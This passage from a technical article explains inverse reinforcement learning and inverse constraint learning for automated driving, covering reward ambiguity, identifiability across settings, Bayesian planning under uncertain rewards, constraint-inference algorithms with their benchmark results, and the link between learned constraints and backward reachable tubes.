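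A smaller change can have the same effect. With a potential of 120 for far instead of 10, the car deliberately closes up even if only one attempt in 100 fails. It also closes up if every attempt succeeds but the planner uses $\gamma = 0.91$ instead of 0.9. Skalse and Abate proved more generally that, under the standard models of behaviour, a perfect fit guarantees nothing if the dynamics or the discount factor differ even slightly. This result concerns the worst reward that fits. An algorithm that favours small weights on a few sensible features may never choose such a reward, though a large neural network has more freedom to do so.

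### Steady following and the car that cuts in

Even when the features look sensible, demonstrations may not determine which reward the driver is optimising. Suppose a driver follows at a steady 25 m/s, 50 m behind a leader at the same speed. One candidate reward penalises any headway below two seconds, and another penalises peak braking. Both give this driver zero, the best possible score, at every moment, and so does any mixture of the two. More hours of the same driving would not distinguish them, and neither would a test on held-out recordings of it.

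Now a car 5 m long cuts in, 25 m ahead measured front to front, travelling at 20 m/s. A planner that cares only about headway brakes as hard as the car can, even with a lorry close behind. A planner that cares only about braking, with a ban on collisions added, chooses the gentlest deceleration that avoids one:

$$\frac{(25-20)^2}{2 \times (25-5)} = 0.625 \text{ m/s}^2 .$$

Eight seconds later, it has matched the other car's speed, and their bumpers are touching. The recorded driver would probably do neither, but the recordings don't show how to weigh the two concerns against each other.

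Drivers never hold a perfectly steady headway, and their small corrections show how strongly they react to small deviations, but the engineer has to extrapolate to large ones. If $x$ is the shortfall in headway, in seconds, the penalties $x^2$ and $x^2 + 10x^4$ are nearly the same for a driver who stays within 0.1 seconds of the target. They are 0.010 and 0.011 at a shortfall of 0.1 seconds, but 1 and 11 at one second. A good driver never gets into most emergencies, so the demonstrations place no limit on the reward there. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in a fixed environment, demonstrations determine the reward only up to shaping and arbitrary changes in situations the expert's behaviour never reaches.

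### What a second setting can reveal

Shaping works because behaviour mixes the immediate reward with the value of what comes later. Recording the driver where actions have different consequences, or where the future counts for less, can separate the two. Cao and colleagues proved that two such settings determine the reward up to an added constant if they are *value-distinguishing*. This means that the equation

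$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

holds only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is the same in every state. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) interprets $w$ and $\tilde w$ as shaping potentials, so the condition says that no real shaping can fit both settings at once. Light and heavy traffic in the two-state example satisfy it. A driver who prefers to stay far in both cannot be following the shaped reward, which predicts tailgating in heavy traffic.

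The theorem assumes that both sets of demonstrations come from the same reward and follow the maximum entropy model, and that the engineer knows $\lambda$, both dynamics and both discount factors. Different dynamics are easier to arrange than different discount factors, which can't be observed directly in a driver. An engineer could vary the dynamics by recording the same person in an empty van and a loaded one. But if the load is glass, the driver may dislike braking more, and then the two recordings would not share a reward.

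*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a form of the condition that a computer can check. For each action $a$, the matrix $I - \gamma P_a$ for the first setting is placed beside the matching matrix for the second, and the results for all the actions are stacked. With $n$ states, the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank $2n-1$. In 100 random trials with 18 states, the rank was always 35, as required. When the dynamics are estimated, the test needs a margin of safety, because small errors can change the rank.

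They also report a negative result that applies to traffic. If part of the state changes independently of the driver and the rest of the state, no number of experts can determine the full reward. One example is the speed of a leading car that ignores the car behind. A bonus that depends only on that speed is the same whatever the follower does, so it never affects the follower's behaviour. Such a bonus in the learned reward does no harm until the machine can influence the leader, for instance by tailgating it.

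A reward can carry over to a new setting without being fully determined. Rolland and colleagues tested this in a grid of squares where wind pushes the agent. After they had observed experts under four different wind patterns, further experts added no information, and the learned reward produced the best policy under a new wind pattern. Restricting the reward to known features also helps. In a model of company investment with 400 states, the rank was 552, below the required 799. The data determined the reward exactly once they assumed it was a weighted sum of three known quantities, but this result depends on having chosen the right quantities.

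*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous even with unlimited ideal feedback, and confirms in 200 random examples that the ambiguity depends on the layout. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides algorithms that choose which dynamics to demonstrate in next, with guarantees on the number of demonstrations needed. In the cut-in example, the settings must also include cut-ins, because changing the van's load will not show how the driver responds to one if none happens.

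### Preferences and mistakes look alike

All these results assume the engineer knows how the driver turns preferences into actions. Suppose a car cuts in and the driver follows one second behind it for three seconds before easing off. The reward this behavior implies depends on whether the driver was comfortable with the gap, noticed the car late, or misjudged its speed.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward plus a *planner*, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, with all its biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. A driver who values a two-second gap and plans well acts like one who wants to crash and always chooses the worst action for that goal. Demonstrations in more settings cannot show which description is correct,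 because both predict the same behaviour in every setting.

Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when there are too many, does little to rule out the second driver, because a computer program for that driver is hardly longer than one for the first. It only has to reverse both the reward and the planner. Some useless explanations are probably simpler than the sensible one, such as a planner that ignores the reward, or a reward of 1 for whatever the driver did. Part of this argument is informal, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is complex. They conclude that an algorithm needs some assumptions about people that observation can't supply.

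The most important of these assumptions, that the demonstrators are trying not to crash and usually know how, are easy to make about driving instructors. They rule out a driver who wants to crash, but not one who may have noticed the cut-in late.

Small errors in the model of the driver are therefore the more practical concern, and Skalse and Abate worked out which ones are harmless. The maximum causal entropy model tolerates a wrong value of $\lambda$, because that only rescales the reward. It does not tolerate a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, however small the error. This matters because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and people seem to discount the future differently from the standard formula. A model that assumes a strictly optimal driver tolerates no error at all. Skalse and Abate also proved that nearly identical behaviour can come from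 opposite rewards, but their proof relies on rewards close to zero, which they consider unlikely in practice.

One approach is to model the demonstrators' mistakes. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models drivers with limited attention in a task with cones, parked cars and patches of ice. For comparison, it gave ordinary IRL, which assumes unlimited attention, an adjustable bonus for driving over ice and another for ice between cones. A positive bonus might reproduce the behaviour of a driver who fails to notice the ice, but a car planning with that bonus would steer towards ice. Modelling attention avoids this problem if the attention model is right. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for learning people's errors assume that people's behaviour stays fixed. That assumption is doubtful for the learner drivers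 in the L2D recordings.

Sometimes an expert's actions look suboptimal because the recorded observations are incomplete. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions optimal. Applied to the drivers who shortened their headway when tailgated, a method like this might point to missing data in the log before anyone concluded that the drivers liked short gaps.

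### Planning with several plausible rewards

Bayesian IRL keeps all the candidate rewards and gives each a probability. It starts from a prior distribution $P(r)$ and updates it with the demonstrations $D$:

$$P(r \mid D) \propto P(r) \prod_t \frac{e^{Q_r(s_t,a_t)/\beta}}{\sum_{a} e^{Q_r(s_t,a)/\beta}},$$

where $Q_r(s,a)$ is the best total reward available after action $a$ if the driver's reward is $r$, and $\beta$ again measures inconsistency.

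Suppose an engineer assigns a 50% probability to each of two rewards, one that penalizes short gaps and one that penalizes braking. Steady following is equally likely under both, so recording more of it does not change these probabilities. Prompt braking at a cut-in has a probability of 0.9 under the first reward and 0.2 under the second. If the driver brakes promptly at one cut-in, the probability of the first reward rises to 82%, and a second prompt response raises it to 95%. An engineer who kept only the best-fitting reward after recording steady following would not know that the other fit equally well.

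The answer depends on the prior, and there is no neutral one. A common choice is to draw every entry of the reward independently and uniformly from −1 to 1. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proves that this prior can favour some policies over others. For example, a driver can leave the motorway now or stay on and choose between two later exits. If the rewards of the three exits are drawn from this prior and staying on carries no penalty, then before any data are seen, leaving now has only a one-in-three chance of being best.

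The car also has to act while the reward is still uncertain. The table shows made-up losses for three responses to the cut-in, each measured against the best response under the same reward.

| Response | Loss if the driver dislikes short gaps | Loss if the driver dislikes braking |
|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 10 | 0 |
| Ease off | 3 | 2 |
| Brake hard | 0 | 9 |

An engineer who chooses one compatible reward and trusts it will have the car either hold speed, which could lose 10, or brake hard, which could lose 9. Planning for the worst plausible reward means easing off, which never loses more than 3. Easing off also has the lowest average loss at even odds. But if the engineer thinks a dislike of braking is 95% likely, holding speed has an average loss of 0.5, compared with 2.05 for easing off.

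Planning for the worst protects against the less likely reward being the true one, which is a good reason to do it when a machine can injure people. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the resulting policy can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. The engineer also has to bound the rewards, since scaling one up would otherwise make its losses arbitrarily large, and the choice of bounds affects the result.

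Their own proposal is to plan with the average of the compatible rewards, which they call the *reward centroid*. Because total reward is linear in the reward function, the policy that does best on the average reward also has the lowest average loss. They put bounds on how much a driver can expect to earn from each state and to lose by a wrong action, instead of on the reward itself. This gives every policy the same weight in the environment where the expert was recorded, and it makes the average easy to calculate. For a strictly optimal expert, after rescaling, it is

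$$\bar r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the expert visited } s \text{ and took } a,\\ 0 & \text{if the expert visited } s \text{ and took another action},\\ 1/k & \text{if the expert never visited } s, \end{cases}$$

where $k$ is the number of actions. For the maximum causal entropy model it is $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$, which is the formula of Cao and colleagues with every $v(s)$ set to zero. An engineer can estimate either from recordings alone, though planning in a new setting still requires its dynamics.

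In visited states, the formula for the optimal expert gives a reward of 1 to whatever the driver did. Armstrong and Mindermann listed this same reward among the useless explanations. It is a reasonable compromise when nothing else is known, but it explains little about why the driver acted. In Lazzati and Metelli's simulations, on ten-by-ten grids where the arrow actions worked in reverse, the resulting policies were mostly attempts to repeat the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited.

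After a cut-in that no demonstration covers, this reward assigns 1/3 to each of the three responses, and 1 per step once the car is back to following as the driver did. The planner therefore returns to a familiar gap as fast as it can, and the reward does not discourage braking hard enough to cause a collision with the car behind. Lazzati and Metelli's method lets the engineer add hard constraints at the planning stage, including one that protects the car behind, but the engineer has to know which constraints to add.

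## Inferring hard limits from safe demonstrations

Inverse constraint learning can infer limits that neither the law nor the machine's specification sets, by searching the demonstrations for places where the operator passed up reward. Suppose a driver in a hurry always goes around a car park, even though cutting through would save a minute. If nothing in the reward explains the detour, the driver probably treats the car park as off-limits. The same driver also never enters a nearby cul-de-sac, but that isn't evidence of a limit, because entering it would gain the driver nothing.

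This reasoning compares the driver's choices with a reward that most methods assume the engineer already knows. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most rewards have the form "do this task while not doing these other things". The task is often easy to write down, for example as minimising travel time, but the things to avoid have to be inferred from the demonstrations. Fixing the reward also removes much of the ambiguity between preferences and limits. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual goal as finding the smallest set of limits that explains the demonstrations given that reward.

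### Three routes to the same destination

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built their method on the maximum entropy model. A limit makes some trajectories impossible, and the remaining ones keep their relative probabilities. If $C$ is the set of forbidden states and actions, and all $N$ demonstrations stay out of it, their log-likelihood is

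$$\ln P(\text{demonstrations} \mid C) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\tau_i) - N \ln Z(C), \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\tau \text{ avoids } C} e^{R(\tau)} .$$

The first term does not depend on $C$, so the most likely limit is the one that removes the most probability from $Z$ without ruling out any demonstration.

Suppose a driver can reach a destination through zone X, through zone Y or around both. Without hard limits, the known reward gives these routes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In all ten demonstrations, the driver goes around both zones.

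| Off-limits | Probability of going around | Log-likelihood of the ten demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | −16.1 |
| Y only | 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 0.29 | −12.5 |
| X only | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 | −9.2 |
| X and Y | 1 | 0 |

With two zones, an engineer can try every combination. With 100 candidate states there are about $10^{30}$ combinations, so Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time. In each round, they forbid the state, action or feature that removes the most remaining probability. Here they forbid X, then Y. This greedy method can miss the best combination, but they proved that after two rounds it removes at least three quarters of the probability that the best pair would remove. For any number of rounds, it removes at least 63% of what the best set of the same size would remove.

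The algorithm also needs a rule for when to stop adding limits. Forbidding something that no demonstration contains can only shrink $Z$, so it never lowers the fit. Forbidding everything the drivers didn't do therefore gives the best fit. Suppose one trip in 20 along the route around X and Y would cut across a petrol station forecourt, and none of the ten demonstrations did. With X and Y already forbidden, forbidding the forecourt too raises the log-likelihood from −0.5 to 0. But drivers with no such limit would avoid the forecourt on all ten trips about 60% of the time.

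Scobee and Sastry stop adding constraints when the next one would reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrated and predicted distributions of trajectories by less than a set threshold. If a share $p$ of the trajectories still allowed would break the new constraint, adding it reduces the divergence by $-\ln(1-p)$. The reduction is 0.69 for X, then 0.92 for Y and 0.05 for the forecourt. Their threshold is 0.1, so the method adds the first two constraints and rejects the third.

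A threshold of 0.1 corresponds to $p \approx 9.5\%$, however many demonstrations there are. The algorithm would still reject the forecourt as a limit after 1,000 clean runs, even though chance could no longer explain them. It would also miss a minimum distance from cyclists that matters on one trip in a hundred. With a lower threshold, it would learn such limits but also more false ones, and false ones were common in Scobee and Sastry's simulations with fewer than ten demonstrations. An engineer with many recordings can instead check whether they include the number of clean runs each candidate limit requires.

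They also tested the method on sixteen volunteers, who walked to a fixed goal around an obstacle. The algorithm treated the floor as a grid of one-foot squares and had no information about the obstacle. Its reward came from ordinary IRL on recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle, but it left out some of the obstacle's squares because forbidding the others already made paths through them unlikely. It also wrongly forbade three squares elsewhere. Recording people with and without the obstacle is a practical way to get a known reward. An engineer could record drivers on an empty track first and then with the hazard in place.

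An error in the reward can lead the algorithm to infer a limit that the operator never had. Suppose zone X is full of potholes that lower its reward by 3, and the engineer's reward leaves them out. With the potholes included, drivers without a limit would take X on only 4.7% of trips, so a set of ten trips would avoid it entirely about 62% of the time. Under the engineer's reward, drivers would take X on half of all trips, so the algorithm forbids X when none of the ten trips uses it.

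The inference also requires every demonstration to respect the limit, which real drivers often fail to do. If one recorded trip passes through X, a constraint forbidding X has a likelihood of zero and is ruled out, even if 999 other drivers went around.

The formula is exact only when each action has one possible outcome. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends it to uncertain outcomes with the maximum causal entropy model. The algorithm estimates both the constraint and the operator's tolerance for risk. For example, a driver on an icy road cannot be certain of staying on one side of the centre line, so the engineer has to infer what risk of crossing it the driver accepts.

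### Why a heavy penalty is different

Ordinary IRL would explain the ten detours with a penalty on X and Y, and even a heavy penalty can turn out to be too small in a new environment. Under the maximum entropy model, a penalty of 10 on each makes a driver enter one of them on only about one trip in 5,500. In a town where the way around is far longer and its reward is lower by 8, the probability becomes

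$$\frac{0.8\,e^{-10}}{0.8\,e^{-10} + 0.2\,e^{-8}} \approx 0.35 .$$

The penalty may still be the correct explanation. A driver who avoids a bus lane to avoid a fine might use it to get a passenger to hospital, and a planner that treated the lane as a hard limit would be stricter than the driver. Ten detours that each give up a little reward fit both explanations. The engineer can distinguish the two explanations only by recording situations where entering the lane would gain much more reward.

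### Learning a limit with a neural network

A road has too many states to test one at a time. Anwar and colleagues instead train a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$ to give each state and action a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). A trajectory's score $\zeta(\tau)$ is the product of the scores of its steps. The algorithm then alternates between a policy and the limit:

1. Use reinforcement learning to train a policy that earns as much reward as possible under the current limit.
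2. Run the policy in a simulator.
3. Raise the score of what the expert did and lower the score of what the policy did, following the gradient

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla \ln \zeta(\tau_i) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[\nabla \ln \zeta(\tau)\big] .$$

4. Repeat until the policy's trajectories match the expert's.

In the three-route example, the first policy goes through X on half its trips and through Y on 30%, so the scores of both zones fall. Later policies go around both zones more often, and the updates shrink to zero once every trip goes around. An extra term in the objective penalises low scores, which serves the same purpose as Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule.

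The method is meant to enforce hard limits, but in practice the limits are soft. The network's scores never quite reach 1, so every action counts as a slight violation, and a threshold of zero would rule out every policy. Anwar and colleagues therefore set the threshold to a very small positive number.

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) describe a different problem, which comes from multiplying the scores. One doubtful step can give an entire trajectory a low score, so the policy may become too cautious. Even if each of 100 steps scores 0.99, the product is only 0.37. They instead value each action separately, so that a policy in a doubtful state still gets credit for returning to a safe one.

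Anwar and colleagues tested their algorithm on simulated walking robots that earn reward for covering distance. Walking backwards was easier, but the robots had a hidden limit of three units back. They learned to respect it and earned about as much reward as the expert. The limit learned on a four-legged robot also transferred to one with two disabled legs and to a simple robot that moves like a point. Two simpler methods failed this transfer test because the limits they learned were too restrictive. The new robots never broke the real limit, but they earned less reward than robots trained with no limit.

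The early policies in this loop break the limit often, so for a car the loop has to run in a simulator.

### Results in motorway traffic

Liu, Luo and colleagues tested four such methods on motorway driving. They divided the highD recordings into 3,041 scenarios. In each run, the learning algorithm controlled one car while the others followed their recorded paths. The hidden limits included a top speed of 40 m/s (144 km/h) and a minimum distance of 20 m from other vehicles.

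Only the surrounding traffic came from human drivers. Nobody knows which limits the recorded drivers were keeping to, so their trajectories could not show whether a method had found the right one. Liu, Luo and colleagues instead trained a driving policy that knew the limit and used its successful runs as the demonstrations. These are the results for policies trained with each learned limit:

| Method | Drives that broke the speed limit | Drives that broke the distance limit | Reward before any violation (speed, distance) |
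|---|---|---|---|
| Limit added to the reward, as in GAIL | 14% | 19% | −19.1, −17.0 |
| Plain classifier | 33% | 33% | −0.3, 3.8 |
| Neural maximum entropy method | 31% | 41% | 1.0, 2.2 |
| Probability distribution over limits | 24% | 31% | −0.9, 4.6 |

The first method broke the limits least often, but its car frequently left the road. The last method, which Liu, Luo and colleagues proposed, learns a range of plausible scores for each action instead of a single score. It had the best balance, but its car still broke the distance limit on nearly a third of drives. The violation rates also varied considerably, with standard deviations of 9 to 17 percentage points.

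The limits were lenient. At highD's average speed of about 30 m/s, a 20 m gap is a headway of 0.67 seconds, while the usual advice is two seconds, or 60 m. Liu, Luo and colleagues had tried 40 m and 60 m, but even policies given those limits drove badly and often left the road to keep their distance. They had also tried top speeds of 30 and 35 m/s, but many recorded cars were already going faster at the start of a scenario. So current methods struggle on this benchmark even with a limit much looser than an engineer would want.

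Experiments with the walking robots included demonstrations that sometimes break the limit. As the share of such demonstrations rose from 20% to 80%, all four methods produced more violations. The neural maximum entropy method was the most robust, but it got much worse at 80%. On small grids, where the learned and true limits could be compared directly, most methods learned limits that were too strict, even when the resulting policy closely matched the expert's.

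Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, learned a limit from recorded human traffic. Their method assigns a cost to each change of state, trains that cost to be low for changes the drivers made, and forbids the planner from exceeding a cost of 0.05. They report that the planner never violated this limit. However, this result measures compliance with the learned limit, which may differ from the drivers' own. The training objective as printed also treats a normalising term as constant, so a cost of zero everywhere would score best, and the planner would then meet the limit whatever it did. Geng and colleagues set the limits on speed, acceleration and following distance by hand.

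### Several tasks, and unknown rewards

Demonstrations of one task reveal a limit only where it affects how that task is done, but demonstrations of other tasks can reveal the rest. The forecourt was on the quickest route for one trip in 20. For a driver going to the street behind it, though, the forecourt might be the obvious shortcut. A few detours by that driver would then be strong evidence of a limit, and one trip across the forecourt would show that there is none.

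In 2023, Kim and others turned this into a method. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the version for one task as a game between three players:

$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda > 0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\Big[ J(\pi_E,\, r - \lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r - \lambda c) \Big],$$

where $J(\pi, f)$ is the expected total of $f$ under policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The policy player looks for behaviour that scores higher than the expert's. The constraint player chooses a cost $c$ that is high where the policy goes and low where the expert goes, and the third player sets its price $\lambda$. With several tasks, each has its own known reward and its own policy, but all share one constraint. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the training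 loop, in which an inner step trains a policy under the current constraint and an outer step trains the constraint as a classifier that separates the policy's states from the expert's.

Demonstrations of several tasks can even make up for not knowing the rewards. Lindner and others published a method for this in 2024, which Liu, Xu and colleagues classify as linear programming. It relies on a limit on expected cost being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so if two policies satisfy the limit, any mixture of them does too, whatever rewards the operators were pursuing.

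Suppose one instructor averages four hard brakings and no close passes an hour, and another averages no hard brakings and six close passes. Both instructors satisfy some unknown limit on a weighted sum of hard brakings and close passes. A policy with two hard brakings and three close passes is halfway between them, so it must also satisfy the limit, but a policy with three hard brakings and four close passes might exceed it.

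The engineer has to know which features the limit depends on, but the instructors need only be safe, not optimal. The inferred limit is cautious because it rules out everything outside the range of the demonstrations, including behaviour that no instructor had any reason to show.

### When ordinary IRL is enough

Training three players at once is difficult, and Hugessen and colleagues showed that the one choosing the multiplier $\lambda$ is often unnecessary. The game uses $\lambda$ and the cost function $c$ only as the product $\lambda c$. If every positive multiple of an allowed cost function is also allowed, the constraint player can choose the product directly. The problem then becomes ordinary IRL with part of the reward already known. If the reward and the cost are also weighted sums of the same features, an engineer can run a standard IRL algorithm and subtract the known reward from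 the result.

The condition holds for weighted sums with any non-negative weights. It fails for a classifier because the output must stay between 0 and 1, so an output of 0.8 cannot be multiplied by ten. Hugessen and colleagues therefore replaced the classifier with a network whose output has no upper bound, and penalised any cost it assigned to the expert's actions. They report that the simplified method matched or outperformed earlier ones on simulated control tasks. It was also easier to implement and tune.

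The equivalence applies to the task and environment of the demonstrations. The simplified method produces a fixed penalty, which may not keep the policy out of X if avoiding X means giving up much more reward in a new task. In the three-player version, the engineer can keep $c$ and compute a new $\lambda$ for the new task, increasing the penalty until the policy satisfies the constraint. An engineer who uses ordinary IRL can get a similar result by forbidding every state whose learned cost exceeds some cut-off, but must choose the cut-off.

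Removing the bound on the cost also means losing the performance guarantees that Kim and others proved for their game, because those guarantees require a bounded set of cost functions. Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it a small loss, since the guarantees often do not hold for large neural networks.

### Using the conditions for an optimal plan

All the methods so far, apart from the one by Lindner and others, compare the demonstrations with complete alternative trajectories. Control engineers often look instead at small changes to the demonstration itself. They rely on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the best plan under a set of limits normally has to satisfy. In words:

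- The plan respects every limit.
- Each limit can only push the plan away from the forbidden side.
- A limit pushes only where the plan touches it.
- At every point, the pull of the reward exactly balances the push of the limits and the dynamics.

Suppose a lorry driver in a convoy saves fuel by following closely, and the known reward is $-(d-10)^2$, which is highest at a distance $d$ of 10 m. The recorded distance is a steady 20 m. The slope of the reward there is $-2(20-10) = -20$, so following more closely would increase the reward. If the driver is acting optimally, the driver must already be at a minimum-distance limit, with a Lagrange multiplier of 20 balancing the slope. The limit is therefore 20 m.

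One demonstration was enough here, whereas ruling out chance can take hundreds of clean runs. The calculation assumes that the driver goes right up to the limit. If the limit was 18 m and the driver kept a 2 m margin, the method would still infer a limit of 20 m. A driver recorded at 10 m would show only that the limit is no higher than 10 m.

Chou and others have developed this approach since 2018. In their first method, according to Scobee and Sastry, they sampled trajectories with a higher reward than the demonstration and reasoned that each must pass through something forbidden. Later they used the KKT conditions directly. The engineer supplies the form of the limit, such as a sphere of unknown radius, and a solver finds the unknown values that bring every demonstration as close as possible to satisfying the conditions. The solver must decide whether the demonstration touches the limit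 at each time step, which makes this a mixed-integer program. Such programs can be solved efficiently when the limit has only a few unknown values. Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, also minimise the error in the KKT conditions, but with an alternating algorithm.

### Imagined violations instead of unsafe data

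The KKT approach usually requires known, smooth dynamics and a known form for the limit. The neural methods require neither, but they must be trained on some violations, either from a simulator or from recordings of less careful policies. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) combines the two approaches in a method called Counterfactual KKT, which learns the limit from safe demonstrations alone.

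The engineer first trains a neural network $\hat f$ on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action. If the form of the limit is known, the engineer can put this model into the mixed-integer program. Zhang and colleagues did so with one demonstration for each of four simulated machines. The method recovered the radius of an obstacle exactly for a quadcopter and gave 0.22 instead of 0.20 for a swimming robot. Two walking robots had to stay in front of a line at −3. The method put the line at −2.98 for one and at −2.05 for the other, an error that would make the second robot more cautious than necessary.

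If the form is unknown, a second network $\hat c(s,a)$ represents the limit, with positive values meaning forbidden. Two kinds of evidence train it. The first is the demonstrations, where the training objective penalises

- any imbalance between the reward, the limit and the dynamics,
- positive values of $\hat c$, since the expert's actions were allowed,
- a push from the limit where the demonstration doesn't touch it, and
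- values far from zero, so that the network cannot place every expert action deep inside the safe region.

The other kind of evidence is imagined. The algorithm takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, adds random noise to the actions to make 64 variations, and uses $\hat f$ to predict where each would lead. It scores each variation by

$$\hat J = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h r(s_h, a_h) + \gamma^H \hat V(s_H),$$

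where $H = 24$ and $\hat V$ estimates the reward still to come after the last step. Without $\hat V$, a variation could score well by racing into a position with no good way out. The algorithm scores the expert's own actions in the same way and keeps only the variations that beat them. It then trains $\hat c$ to have a clearly positive average along each one that it keeps.

Zhang and colleagues' proof of why this should work assumes that the expert's trajectory is the best the limit allows and that the predictions of states and future reward are exact. If a higher-scoring variation never broke the limit, the expert could have done better by following it, which contradicts the first assumption. So every higher-scoring variation must break the limit somewhere.

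The predictions are not exact in practice, so Zhang and colleagues checked the kept variations against the true limits of five simulated walking tasks. Between 92% and 100% of them contained a violation. The violations sometimes took several steps to develop. In the task with a forbidden position, none of the variations had broken the limit after one step, but 83% were breaking it at the last step.

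Like Counterfactual KKT, ICSDICE works from fixed recordings, but it needs some from policies that may have broken the limit. In four simulated mazes, the average overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions was 0.71 for Counterfactual KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE, measured as the area the regions shared divided by the total area they covered. A planner using the regions learned by Counterfactual KKT spent 4 to 9% of its time inside the true forbidden region, compared with 14 to 21% for ICSDICE. A planner with the true map spent up to 6% of its time there because its controller cut across corners.

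On the walking tasks, they counted how many of 1,000 time steps broke the limit, averaged over ten training runs:

| Robot | Hidden limit | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Four-legged | Speed of the joints | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| One-legged | Angle of the foot | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah | Position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Two-legged | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

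Counterfactual KKT did better on every task, but it did not come close to enforcing a hard limit on any of them. The two-legged robot still went too fast 7% of the time. The title's claim of using no unsafe data also applies only to learning the limit. Zhang and colleagues trained the walking policies on 200,000 recorded steps from policies that may have broken the limit, after removing the steps that violated the learned version.

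Both kinds of evidence were necessary. When trained only on the imagined violations, the network marked every step in that data set as forbidden, and the robots earned very little reward. With only the KKT terms, it was too permissive on four of the five tasks. Treating each time step separately was a compromise. The full conditions link neighbouring steps through the dynamics, but training with them either failed numerically or produced policies that earned almost no reward.

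The method still needs the reward, including its slope. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a neural network trained to predict its values, the half-cheetah's violations rose from 54 to 134. Violations fell to 51 when the network was also trained to match the reward's slope, but this training requires the true slope, and an engineer who has that has little need to learn the reward.

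The assumption that the expert is optimal is harder to accept for driving. If a driver habitually braked earlier than was optimal under the reward, the algorithm would find variations that brake later, keep them because they score higher, and train the network to classify them as forbidden, even though no constraint prevented the driver from braking later.

The dynamics model may also lack data on extreme actions. On the walking tasks, the actions ranged from −1 to 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 2, so more than 60% of the varied actions ended up at one extreme or the other. In a car, the extremes would be full throttle, full braking or full steering lock, which recordings of careful drivers seldom include. Engineers can fill that gap without unsafe data by recording hard braking and steering on an empty test track.

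## What a learned limit means, and how to enforce it

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary queue of traffic and can brake at no more than 7 m/s². It needs $20^2/(2 \times 7) = 28.6$ m to stop, so if it is still travelling at 20 m/s when it is 10 m from the queue, it will crash. Recordings of safe drivers contain neither the crash nor the earlier state in which it has become unavoidable.

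Control engineers distinguish the *failure set*, which contains the states in which the accident has already happened, from the *backward reachable tube*, which also contains the states from which the machine can no longer reliably avoid the accident, given its dynamics and the worst disturbance considered. For this car, the tube is every state in which the distance to the queue is less than $v^2/14$. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that inverse constraint learning recovers the tube rather than the failure set.

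### Why safe demonstrations fit both sets

Let $F$ be the failure set and $P(\pi)$ whatever the expert is trying to maximise. The lemma of Qadri and colleagues compares two problems:

$$\max_\pi P(\pi) \;\text{ such that } \pi \text{ never enters } F, \qquad \max_\pi P(\pi) \;\text{ such that } \pi \text{ never enters } \mathrm{BRT}(F),$$

where $\mathrm{BRT}(F)$ is the tube. The two problems have the same solutions. A policy that enters the tube ends up in the failure set, so a policy that avoids failure for good must avoid the tube as well. The failure set lies inside the tube, so a policy that avoids the tube also avoids failure. One driver may be thinking "don't hit the queue" and another "never get closer than my stopping distance", but they drive identically, and more recordings would not tell them apart.

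The theorem covers what the algorithm returns. It uses the maximum entropy model and starts with a limit that forbids nothing, so the first policy visits every state at least occasionally. The algorithm then trains a classifier to separate that policy's states from the expert's. The best possible classifier gives state $s$ the score

$$\hat c(s) = \ln \frac{\rho_{\text{policy}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

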